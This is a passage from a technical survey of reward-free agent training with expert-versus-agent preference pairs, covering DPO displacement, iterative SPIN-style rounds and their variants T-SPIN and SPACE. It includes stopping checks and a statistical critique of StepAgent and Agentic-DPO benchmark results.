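At a mean of 1.0, the policy matches the expert and the margin is 1. At a mean of 2.0, the margin is 6, so the DPO loss is lower, but the expert's action is five standard deviations from the mean. The DPO loss keeps pushing the mean past the expert's action because the loss always falls as the mean moves further above 0.8. With an anchor of weight 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a mean of about 1.02.

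In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse of this kind in simulated robots. They started from policies that earned high rewards but often broke safety limits, and fine-tuned them on about 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. At each state in a safe trajectory, they preferred the recorded action to one sampled from the current policy, as in expert–agent training. At states in unsafe trajectories, they preferred the sampled action. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term on the safe actions.

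Without the SFT term, the robots became safer, but their reward fell sharply within the first 10,000 steps. With it, they kept most of their reward and stayed within the safety limit on 11 of 12 tasks. Verma and colleagues add that the term keeps the sampled actions sensible, which matters because a policy that has drifted produces poor comparisons for its own further training. PREFINE does use rewards, since it sorts trajectories by reward and safety cost. Its policies are also more complex than a single normal distribution, so the example above only suggests why reward fell without the SFT term.

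### What to log during training

The loss and the margin can't reveal displacement, so the log has to follow the two actions separately. On a fixed set of held-out pairs, a developer can record:

- the change in log-probability of the expert action and of the agent action since the start of training
- the same changes counted only from the first token where the two actions differ
- the share of pairs in which the expert action has lost probability, because a few long replies can dominate an average
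- the average probability of the model's most likely next token
- the log-probability of correct outputs on a few tasks that the pairs don't cover

Log-probabilities show that the expert action has lost probability but not which actions have gained it. To find out, the developer can sample actions at the same states and count how many make the expert's decision, the agent's old decision, some other valid decision, or no valid call. The patterns below are inferences from the mathematics and experiments above.

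| Expert action | Agent action | Other signs | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | More samples make the expert's decision | Training is working | Continue |
| Rises | Rises as much | Margin stays near zero | Cloning outweighs the pairs | Give the pairs more weight |
| Steady | Falls very far | Other tasks get worse | The margin comes only from suppression | Stop earlier or raise beta |
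| Falls | Falls further | Samples make the same decision in other words | Benign displacement | Watch, but don't intervene yet |
| Falls | Falls further | Samples contain third choices or invalid calls | Harmful displacement | Strengthen the anchor and inspect similar pairs |
| Falls | Falls further | The most likely token gains nearly everywhere | Squeezing | Drop pairs whose agent action is already very unlikely |
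| Falls | Rises | Loss rises | Conflicting pairs or steps that are too large | Check the labels and lower the learning rate |

Frequent logging matters most early in the run. In Yuan's experiment, most of the damage to the label task happened while the margin, multiplied by beta, was between 1 and 3, well before it reached its final value of about 7. Part of the damage was a brief spike in badly formatted answers that a check at the end would have missed.

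The measurements should also use the numerical precision the finished agent will run at. Yuan trained with weights compressed to four bits, and the margins differed by a factor of up to 3.4 when remeasured on the uncompressed model. The rule for matching answers also affects measured accuracy. Midway through training, field extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact text comparison but 98.8% once "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

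## Repeating the training with fresh agent actions

Pairs of expert and agent actions go out of date as training succeeds. Suppose that in Mei Davis's case, training lowers the probability of the exchange call from 0.6 to 0.01, but the agent now sometimes transfers her to a human. Training on the old pair keeps lowering the probability of the exchange call, which the agent now rarely makes, and the pair doesn't include the transfer. Sampling the agent's actions again captures its current mistakes. A round is one cycle of sampling and training. Only the rejected half of each pair changes between rounds, because the expert actions come from the same recordings.

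One prompt in SPIN's chat data asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model invented percentages, such as 55% by car. After only one round of training, it wrote that it had no access to current figures, much as the dataset's answer does, so the invented percentages were no longer a good example of its mistakes.

Training longer on the old pairs helps less than a new round with fresh ones. When Chen and colleagues extended SPIN's first round, most of the improvement came in the first two passes over the data, and the model never reached the score that a second round gave. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar method for maths problems, with pairs made from the model's own right and wrong solutions. Two rounds gave 78.0% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for one round on twice as much data.

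### How SPIN and Agentic-DPO run their rounds

At the start of each round, SPIN uses the latest model to generate new responses and as the new reference model. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds with 50,000 prompts and two passes over the data per round. From the second round on, they kept the previous round's rejected responses and added the new ones.

| Round | Rejected responses | Beta | Peak learning rate | Average score | Gain |
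|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 58.14 | |
| 1 | 50,000, from the starting model | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 100,000, from the last two models | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 100,000, from the last two models | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 100,000, from the last two models | 5.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 63.16 | 0.19 |

The score is the average of six benchmarks. School maths (26.76 to 38.97) and a test of truthful answers (43.73 to 54.90) accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain, and the general knowledge score fell slightly.

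Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was close to its limit. The last gain is weak evidence for this, because the fourth round's settings would have let the model change very little anyway. At a beta of 5, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once the margin reaches 0.44, when the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of only 1.6.

Agentic-DPO uses the warmed-up model as a fixed reference. In each round, Chen and Yuille copy the current policy and draw just enough expert actions for that round's updates. The copy then generates new agent actions at the states those expert actions came from. Chen and Yuille use five rounds for every model and benchmark.

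*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs (2025)*, which studies models that describe images, argues for updating the reference model during training, because margins measured against a fixed reference become large in later stages and the gradients fade. This is a concern at a beta of 0.1, where a margin of 50 reduces the gradient weight to 0.007, but not at Agentic-DPO's much lower beta.

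### What happens if each round is solved exactly

The one-round solution derived earlier gives the policy that each round approaches. Suppose that training finds this policy exactly every time, with plain samples from the agent and many expert actions at each state. For any two actions at a state, let $x$ be the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Its value is $x_t$ under the policy after $t$ rounds, $x_E$ under the expert and $x_{\text{ref}}$ under a frozen reference.

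With a moved reference, the latest policy is both the reference and the source of the agent actions, so

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{1}{\beta}(x_E - x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} - x_E = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)(x_t - x_E)$$

If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies the log-gap to the expert by $1 - 1/\beta$, so the gap shrinks only if beta is above 0.5. At a beta of 5, each round leaves 0.8 of the gap. At a beta of 0.1, the gap grows ninefold and changes sign every round. Three of SPIN's four rounds used a beta below 0.5, where exact solutions would move further from the expert each round.

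With a frozen reference, each round starts the calculation again from $x_{\text{ref}}$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}(x_E - x_t), \qquad x^* = \frac{x_E + \beta\,x_{\text{ref}}}{1+\beta}, \qquad x_{t+1} - x^* = -\frac{1}{\beta}(x_t - x^*)$$

The resting point $x^*$ is a geometric mix of the expert and the reference, with weight $1/(1+\beta)$ on the expert. Each round multiplies the agent's difference from $x^*$ by $-1/\beta$, so rounds solved exactly converge only if $\beta$ is above 1, which gives the expert less than half the weight.

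In the earlier two-action example, the expert chooses the return 90% of the time and the agent starts at 25%. The table shows how often the agent would choose the return after each exact round.

| Reference | Beta | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Moved | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
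| Moved | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.90, never reached |
| Moved | 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.90, never reached |
| Frozen | 5 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Frozen | 2 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Frozen | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.63, never reached |
| Frozen | 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.87, never reached |

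Keeping the previous round's responses, as SPIN does, would delay the first swing back by one round at a beta of 0.1, but wouldn't prevent it.

### Why short training hides the swings

Real runs don't swing like this, because they stop long before the exact solution. At a beta of 0.1, the first exact round would change the log-ratio by 33. A change of 3.3 is enough to match the expert. Two passes at SPIN's tiny learning rate very probably end much nearer to 3.3 than to 33.

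Suppose each round covers only a fraction $f$ of the distance to its exact solution. With a moved reference, each round multiplies the log-gap by $1 - f/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy matches the expert after one round if $f$ is 0.1, and it converges for any $f$ below 0.2. With a frozen reference, the factor is $1 - f(1 + 1/\beta)$. At Agentic-DPO's $\beta$ of 0.008, convergence requires $f$ below about 1.6%, which is plausible when each round uses its pairs about once.

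If the rounds are short enough, the policy moves smoothly to the resting point at any beta. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different argument. It finds that if the preferred responses stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current policy, the DPO gradient is close to the SFT gradient plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A low beta makes that penalty weak. At a beta of 0.008, the resting point in the two-action example is 89.8%, close to the expert's 90%.

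Low beta is therefore dangerous in long rounds and fairly safe in short ones. A developer who wants more training at a low beta should try resampling more often before adding more updates to each round. This is an inference from a simplified model that leaves out Agentic-DPO's SFT anchor and its choice of the most probable mistake.

### When the agent starts to agree with the expert

In several experiments, scores stopped rising after a few rounds and then fell. Deng and colleagues trained StepAgent for up to nine rounds. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the DPO variant peaked after three rounds and the variant with a separate discriminator after seven, and both then declined. Deng and colleagues suggest that as the agent improves, its actions no longer contrast clearly with the expert's.

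Chen and Yuille tried zero to five rounds on StableToolBench. Their 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more slowly without clear overfitting, and the 9-billion-parameter model needed only one round. Chen and Yuille suggest this is because a larger model's first mistakes are already close to the useful decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that the model had little left to gain, since it scored 92.2% with augmented SFT alone and 94.1% with the full method.

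The usual explanation for the decline is that the contrast between expert and agent actions vanishes. If the two actions are identical, every policy has a margin of zero and the same loss, $\log 2$. Yibo Wang and others, who developed both of the remedies described below, attribute SPIN's instability to this.

But a constant loss has a zero gradient, so identical pairs can't make the model worse. And matching the expert's distribution doesn't make all the pairs identical. If the expert and the agent both choose the return 90% of the time, their actions coincide in 82% of pairs. The expert chooses the return in half of the remaining pairs and the exchange in the other half. The gradients from these two halves cancel at the current policy, where the loss is lowest, as SPIN's proof implies. The minimum is very shallow, however. At a beta of 0.1, doubling the ratio between the two actions' probabilities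 raises the average loss by only about 0.0001.

The damage more likely comes from the few pairs in which the expert and agent actions still differ. With only one recorded expert action per state, no other pair offsets one in which the expert happened to choose the rarer of two good actions. Optimisers such as Adam also enlarge small gradients, so a few doubtful pairs can still produce full-sized updates. Agentic-DPO supports this explanation, because its smallest model still overfitted even though its filter removes identical decisions before training. In the spreadsheet experiments, too, correct formulas made up a growing share of the rejected ones as training went on.

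Repetition is another possible cause. WebShop has 1,938 training trajectories of about five turns each, and StepAgent makes one pass over them per round, so after nine rounds the model has trained on every expert action nine times. Fresh agent actions don't prevent the model from memorising the expert actions. Deng and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a loss of contrast.

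*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem in models that write and judge their own responses. The internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses become more similar over the rounds, which weakens the DPO gradient. The paper proposes taking the rejected responses from an earlier model, which is also the main idea of T-SPIN.

### T-SPIN: keeping the first model's mistakes

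Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add a third response to each pair. T-SPIN samples it once from the initial model and keeps it for every later round. For an agent, this would be the action $a^0$ that the warmed-up model took at the same state. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^E\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s)}\right) + w\,\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

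Here $\alpha$ serves as DPO's beta and defaults to 1. The weight $w$ is zero in the first round, when the current and initial models are the same, and 0.1 afterwards.

The first term of the loss trains the model to prefer the expert's action over the current agent's, and the second to prefer the current agent's over the initial agent's. Suppose the agent has learned to make Mei Davis's return call, as the expert did. The first term is now constant because the two actions are the same, but the second still trains the model to prefer the return over the exchange that the initial agent would have made. If all three actions differ, the first term lowers the probability of the current agent's action and the second raises it, with a tenth of the first term's weight if the two log-ratios are equal.

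T-SPIN also drops the reference model. SPIN's derivation penalises a policy for moving away from the previous model, and T-SPIN replaces this penalty with a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. If $c(s,a)$ is the score that the discriminating player gives an action, the best policy is proportional to $e^{c(s,a)/\alpha}$. Solving for the score gives $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a term that depends only on the state, which cancels in every comparison.

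Wang and colleagues dropped the reference because of a mismatch they found in SPIN. In nearly half of the second round's training samples, the dataset's response had a higher implicit reward but a lower likelihood than the model's own response. Training had improved the dataset's response relative to the reference, but the model was still more likely to write its own. With T-SPIN, the average likelihood of the dataset's responses stayed above that of the model's responses in all three rounds they plotted.

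Removing the reference changes the target, though, unless the expert always takes the same action at a given state. In the calculation above, removing it is equivalent to freezing a reference that gives every action the same probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the first term's fixed point in the two-action example is 75%, compared with the expert's 90%, and exact rounds would oscillate around that fixed point without converging.

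Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN with 50,000 chat examples and two 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN without initial responses | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
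| Zephyr, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

SFT on the full set of 200,000 examples scored 42.01 with Zephyr and 44.17 with Mistral, so T-SPIN scored higher with a quarter of the data.

SPIN's small decline with Zephyr, from 41.14 to 40.62, combines larger changes in both directions. Between the third and fifth rounds, its score for following instructions rose from 14.46 to 22.88, while its score for general knowledge fell from 57.74 to 53.59. T-SPIN's gains are also uneven, with instruction following and school maths accounting for almost 90% of Zephyr's total improvement.

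The version of T-SPIN without the initial responses is the best test of whether the vanishing contrast makes training unstable. It ended 1.7 points below full T-SPIN, so comparing against the initial responses seems to help. But it kept improving slightly after the third round, which is unexpected if the loss of contrast alone causes instability.

Chen and colleagues' original SPIN also improved in every round. They kept the previous round's rejected responses, whereas Wang and colleagues used only the newest 50,000. Keeping old responses preserves some contrast, much as T-SPIN's third response does. Chen and colleagues also used a lower learning rate in the last two rounds, which may have helped.

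### SPACE: scoring each action separately

Largely the same team proposed a different remedy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, replace the comparison within each pair with two separate classifications. For each action, the model estimates whether it came from the expert or the agent. With one agent action per expert action, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(r(a^E)\right) + \log\sigma\left(-r(a^A)\right)\right], \qquad r(a) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}$$

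where $\pi_t$ is the model from the previous round. This is noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that learns a distribution by telling its samples from those of a known one.

When the agent's action is identical to the expert's, the SPACE loss still depends on that action's probability. The loss is 1.39 if the action keeps its previous probability and 1.63 if the probability rises or falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. These pairs therefore discourage the policy from changing the action's probability, whereas in SPIN they have no effect.

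Separate scores also guard against likelihood displacement. In Mei Davis's case, DPO gives the same loss to a policy that raises the probability of the return call to 0.4 and one that lowers it to 0.1. The SPACE loss is 0.81 for the first policy and 1.22 for the second. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SPIN lowered the implicit reward of the dataset's responses during the first round, while SPACE raised it.

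The SPACE paper proves that the expert's distribution has the lowest loss in any round, and that a model stays there once it reaches it. An exact round therefore takes the policy straight to the expert from any starting point, as it would in SPIN with a beta of 1. SPIN's theorem also provides the second guarantee, but SPACE avoids the growth of small errors that occurs in exact SPIN rounds at a low beta. Both guarantees assume unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, so they don't rule out the model memorising a small set of recordings.

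The next table compares the two methods on ten benchmarks, a slightly different set from the one used for T-SPIN.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
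| Zephyr, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round, and SPIN peaked in the third with both models. But SPACE was already ahead after the first round, when the contrast between the dataset and the model was greatest. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than the shrinking contrast, perhaps less displacement or an effective beta of 1. With Zephyr, most of the final difference appeared after SPIN's peak, so stopping SPIN there would have reduced the gap to 0.75 points.

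Bounding the margin was not enough to produce steady gains. A self-play version of IPO, which gives the margin a finite target, finished at 48.42 with Mistral, the same as when it started.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of agent responses per dataset response. With Mistral, using three responses instead of one raised the first-round score from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83. Using seven responses gave 51.75 and took about 18 hours per round, compared with 4 hours for one. Deng and colleagues found a similar limit for agents, where sampling up to three actions per state helped but sampling more did not. Neither T-SPIN nor SPACE has results on agents. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work on SPACE.

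### When to stop

This kind of training is expected to plateau. Li and colleagues point out that self-play on fixed demonstrations can't improve a model indefinitely, because the imitation target limits how good the model can get. SPIN and SPACE have no built-in way to detect when the model has reached that limit, and the developer has to choose the number of rounds beforehand.

Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, accuracy rose by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points over four rounds, much as in SPIN. Two or three rounds are a reasonable first plan for an agent. The following checks, which don't require a reward, can help decide whether to run fewer or more. They are inferred from the calculations and experiments above, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

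1. Set aside some expert trajectories before the first round. After every round, measure how often the agent's decision matches the expert's at those states, and save the model. Stop after two rounds in a row without a new best score, and return to the best model. One bad round is too little evidence: in Wang and colleagues' run with Zephyr, SPIN's score dipped in the second round and reached its peak in the third.

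2. Test whether the pairs still contain something to learn. Before a round, sample one plain action per held-out state and drop those identical to the expert's. After the round, count how many of these pairs have a positive margin. A share near one half means that training found no general difference between the agent and the expert. Agentic-DPO's filtered pairs are unsuitable for this test, because choosing the most probable mistake makes the two halves differ by construction.

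3. Read about 50 of the remaining disagreements. If the agent's action is acceptable in roughly half of them, another round will mostly teach the expert's habits.

4. Adjust the number of updates to the number of pairs. Once each sample matches the expert 95% of the time, Agentic-DPO's four samples yield a pair at only about 19% of states. From 3,786 expert actions, that leaves roughly 700 pairs, and a round of the original length would repeat them several times.

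5. Look for rounds that undo each other. Record the log-ratio of a few common alternatives, such as the return and the exchange, after every round. If it keeps crossing the expert's value, the rounds are too long for the chosen beta. Go back to an earlier model and use fewer updates per round. With a moved reference, raising beta also works; with a frozen one, it also pulls the resting point towards the reference.

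6. Compare agreement on the training states with agreement on the held-out ones. If the first rises while the second falls, the model is memorising the recordings. New agent actions won't fix that, but expert trajectories saved for later rounds might.

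## Testing the trained agent

Training on expert–agent pairs usually also includes a warm-up, an SFT anchor and rewritten copies of the data. Each of these can raise the agent's score on its own. To measure the effect of the pairs, a test must compare the agent with others that start from the same model and learn from the same recordings.

### What a fair test compares

| Compare the agent with | What a difference shows |
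|---|---|
| A model cloned on the same recordings | The combined effect of everything added to cloning |
| A model cloned on the same rewritten data, for as many updates | The effect of the agent actions |
| A model trained with trajectory-level DPO, such as ETO | Whether single actions or whole attempts are better to compare |
| A model trained with online reinforcement learning, such as GRPO | What the agent loses by never acting in the environment |

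Methods should be compared after equal training, because training one for longer can make it look better. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* first finds the best number of updates for cloning, then uses the same number for its own methods. Results should list the sampling, environment calls and updates each method used next to its score.

Test tasks should not be used to decide when to stop training. Suppose ten saved versions of an agent are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score about 6 points above its true ability. The real bias is smaller, because versions tested on the same tasks tend to fail on the same ones. Deng and colleagues found that StepAgent's DPO variant peaked on WebShop after three rounds, but their WebShop data has no validation tasks. If they used those results to choose the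 number of rounds, their WebShop score is probably a little too high.

### StepAgent's results

Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to imitate expert trajectories, then trained it further in several ways. The table gives the average final reward on WebShop, the percentage of tasks completed on ALFWorld, and the percentage of exactly right answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches. The last column averages the scores across all seven of their datasets.

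| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | HotpotQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.6 | 67.8 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| PPO with the final reward | 63.2 | 67.9 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| SPIN on whole trajectories | 65.4 | 71.9 | 34.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 65.7 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 53.2 |
| StepAgent, DPO loss | 67.2 | 75.5 | 38.1 | 55.1 |
| StepAgent, discriminator | 67.6 | 76.1 | 37.8 | 55.4 |

Comparing whole trajectories gave about two thirds of the DPO variant's improvement over SFT. Comparing single steps added another 1.9 points on average, without using a reward.

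These differences are small for the number of test tasks. A success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

ALFWorld's test set has 134 tasks, so a success rate of 75.5% has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the SFT and StepAgent models had attempted separate sets of this size, the 7.7-point gap between them would have a standard error of 5.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

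Because the models attempted the same tasks, results for each task would allow a more sensitive test. The gap is about ten tasks. If StepAgent solved 15 tasks that SFT failed and failed 5 that SFT solved, the exact p-value would be 0.04, but with counts of 25 and 15 it would be 0.15. Deng and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the actual results.

They also don't state how many times they trained each model. Several ALFWorld scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks. For example, one score is 67.8%, but 91 tasks out of 134 would be 67.9%. The scores may therefore be averages over several runs, but there are no standard deviations to show how much the runs varied.

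Across seven datasets and two base models, the DPO variant beat ETO in all 14 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 3.1 points. This consistency is more convincing than any single score because sampling error alone would rarely produce it, but tuning StepAgent more carefully than ETO could.

### Agentic-DPO's results

Chen and Yuille include most of the comparisons that a fair test needs. The table gives their results in per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs for τ-bench. DFT is a variant of SFT that changes the weights in the cloning loss and uses no agent actions.

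| Training | τ-bench retail | StableToolBench | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 ± 1.8 | 65.2 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 78.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewritten copies | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 33.0 ± 3.0 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 88.6 | Not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 94.1 | 64.4 |

Chen and Yuille don't state the number of τ-bench test tasks. The benchmark's retail test set has 115, and all seven τ-bench scores in the table are possible averages over three runs of 115 tasks. Most of their scores for the smaller models can't be averages over three such runs, perhaps because they tested those models more times.

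With 115 tasks, a single run that scores 41.4% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Repeated runs reduce this somewhat but can't remove the error from the choice of tasks. Even if we ignore the repeats, Agentic-DPO leads SFT by 3.3 standard errors and SFT with rewritten copies by 2.9, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either lead.

The comparison with GRPO is much less precise. Agentic-DPO leads by 1.4 points, with a standard error of 6.5. Treating the three runs as if each had used different tasks would lower the standard error to 3.7, but the result would still be consistent with a true difference anywhere from 6 points in GRPO's favour to 9 points in Agentic-DPO's.

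GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage. Chen and Yuille used groups of four attempts on StableToolBench and note that the attempts in a group often all succeeded or all failed, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four but only 19% of groups of 16. Each GRPO step took more than eight times as long as an Agentic-DPO step, but the total time saved also depends on how many steps each method needs.

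Agentic-DPO scored 19.7 points higher than SFT on τ-bench, but DFT gained 11.3 points over SFT without using the agent actions. This makes it harder to credit those actions with the whole gain. The remaining 8.4-point gap between DFT and Agentic-DPO is only 1.3 standard errors.

The SFT baseline also looks weak. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, cloning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 6.0% to 35.9% on τ-bench's retail tasks, a gain of 29.9 points. Chen and Yuille's model gained only 5.2 points from cloning. The two experiments used different models and recordings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But better recordings or better-tuned cloning might have produced much of the improvement that Chen and Yuille got from pairs.

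It is unclear whether Chen and Yuille's agents trained on the test tasks. The paper describes the training data only as "released retail trajectories" and the test as the original released retail tasks. τ-bench's training split has no demonstrations, so *Agent Learning via Early Experience* used ones that a language model helped to generate. The lack of demonstrations in that split makes it more likely that the released trajectories came from the test tasks. The low SFT score is evidence against this, because a model trained to imitate solutions to the test tasks should probably solve more than 21.7% of them.

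Anyone with the training file could determine whether it overlaps with the test tasks by comparing their customers, order numbers and requests. An overlap could help every trained model in the table, but it would give the most help to the methods that memorise best. The scores would then be a poor measure of how well the agents handle new customers.

Chen and Yuille report conflicting scores on altered StableToolBench tasks for the 2-billion-parameter model after SFT with rewritten copies. The score is 81.1% in the main results, but the scores in the breakdown by type of alteration average 61.3%. Both sets of figures are supposed to use the same middle level of difficulty. They agree for plain SFT (52.3% and 52.4%) and are close for Agentic-DPO (85.5% and 87.5%).

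The benefit of adding pairs on altered tasks is therefore 4.4 points by one set of figures and 26.2 by the other. A failed training run that affected only the breakdown could explain the difference. The standard deviation for SFT with rewritten copies is more than 20 points in the breakdown but 2.8 in the main results, though the larger figure may also include variation between kinds of task.

### States the expert never visited

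Every training pair starts from a state in the expert's recordings, whatever the beta, reference model or number of rounds. Sampling new agent actions in those states shows what the agent would do there now, but not what it would do two turns after a mistake.

Suppose a task takes 20 turns and the agent has a fixed probability of making the right decision at each expert state. After its first wrong decision, it either recovers and completes the task or fails.

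| Right decisions at expert states | Tasks with no mistake | Success if it never recovers | Success if it recovers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 36% | 68% |
| 98% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 99% | 82% | 82% | 91% |

At 98% accuracy, learning to recover from half its mistakes would help the agent about as much as halving its error rate. Training on pairs targets only the error rate directly, but it may also improve recovery, because the states after a mistake resemble some of the expert's states.

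Two of Agentic-DPO's three benchmarks can't measure whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes. Mind2Web scores each step against a fixed recording, and Chen and Yuille describe their StableToolBench evaluation as a single-turn exact match. Both score decisions at states that someone else reached, and both can mark a sensible alternative as wrong, which favours a method that trains the agent to reproduce the recorded decision. In τ-bench, the third benchmark, the agent's mistakes affect what happens next, and scores are by far the lowest there.

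A more informative test would start with full episodes. The developer runs each agent several times per task and records the first turn at which it makes a decision the expert would not accept. The success rate among episodes with such a decision measures how well the agent recovers, but only roughly, because a better agent may make these decisions only on harder tasks.

Perturbed starts make the comparison fairer. The warmed-up model handles the first five turns of each task, and each agent under test takes over from the same point. Some of these starting states will contain mistakes that a real agent made. The developer can also change the environment, for example by making an item unavailable after the agent has offered it.

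To test recovery directly, the developer executes a wrong action before handing over to the agent, so that the database matches the history. The agent can correct a mistake such as looking up the wrong order, but it can't undo Mei Davis's exchange. No agent could earn full marks on her task once the exchange is made, but the developer can still check whether the agent tells her what happened and transfers her to a human, or claims to have made the return.

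The most useful result is how far each agent's score drops compared with a normal start. If the cloned agent and the agent trained on pairs both drop by 20 points, the pairs have improved decisions on the expert's path without improving recovery. If two agents score around 50% and differ by 10 points, the test needs about 390 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 115 tasks per agent, the difference would have to be about 18 points. Testing both agents from the same starting states can reduce the number of tasks needed.

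These tests use an environment and a measure of success, but training can still be reward-free. A developer who has only recordings can measure how often the agent agrees with the expert on held-out states, but this doesn't show whether the agent can recover from mistakes.

### The ceiling set by the expert

The label in each pair says that the expert was right. Suppose this is true at 95% of recorded states, and that each state has only one right action. The developer samples one agent action per state and drops identical pairs. If the agent never repeats the expert's particular mistakes, the share of pairs that train it *against* the right action grows with its ability:

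| Agent's own accuracy | Pairs that reject the right action |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 98% | 71% |

Li and colleagues warn that these pairs can destabilise training. Their number hardly changes between the last two rows, but their share rises because the useful pairs disappear as the agent improves.

An expert's random mistakes limit the agent less than systematic ones do. Suppose an expert chooses correctly 80% of the time at each of ten steps and one mistake ruins the task. The expert succeeds in only 11% of attempts, but an agent that always takes the expert's most common action succeeds every time. A beta below 1 can push the agent towards these most common actions. But if the expert always makes the same mistake in the same situation, the recordings contain nothing to correct it.

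Removing the expert's failed trajectories before training can also help the agent outperform the expert. Deng and colleagues removed them from GPT-4's trajectories for question answering. On the MuSiQue dataset, StepAgent's DPO variant with Llama 3 8B scored 34.4%, while GPT-4 scored 28.2%. SFT alone scored 30.6%, so training on the pairs added 3.8 points of the 6.2-point advantage over GPT-4. Part of the advantage may come from learning the dataset's answer format, since the score requires an exact match. On another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained model scored 51.3%, well below GPT-4's 64.8%.

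### What rewards and interaction add

Deng and colleagues combined the step rewards from StepAgent's discriminator variant with the final score from the environment, which raised the average over seven datasets by only 0.5 points. The result on ALFWorld rose by 0.1 points, and the result on 2WikiMultihopQA did not rise.

The same experiment was supposed to show the effect of the final reward alone, but its figures are unreliable. The row for StepAgent with only a final reward matches ETO's scores on all seven datasets. The accompanying text gives different figures for WebShop and ScienceWorld, 67.2 and 63.6, which are the scores of StepAgent's DPO variant in the main results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the step rewards contribute.

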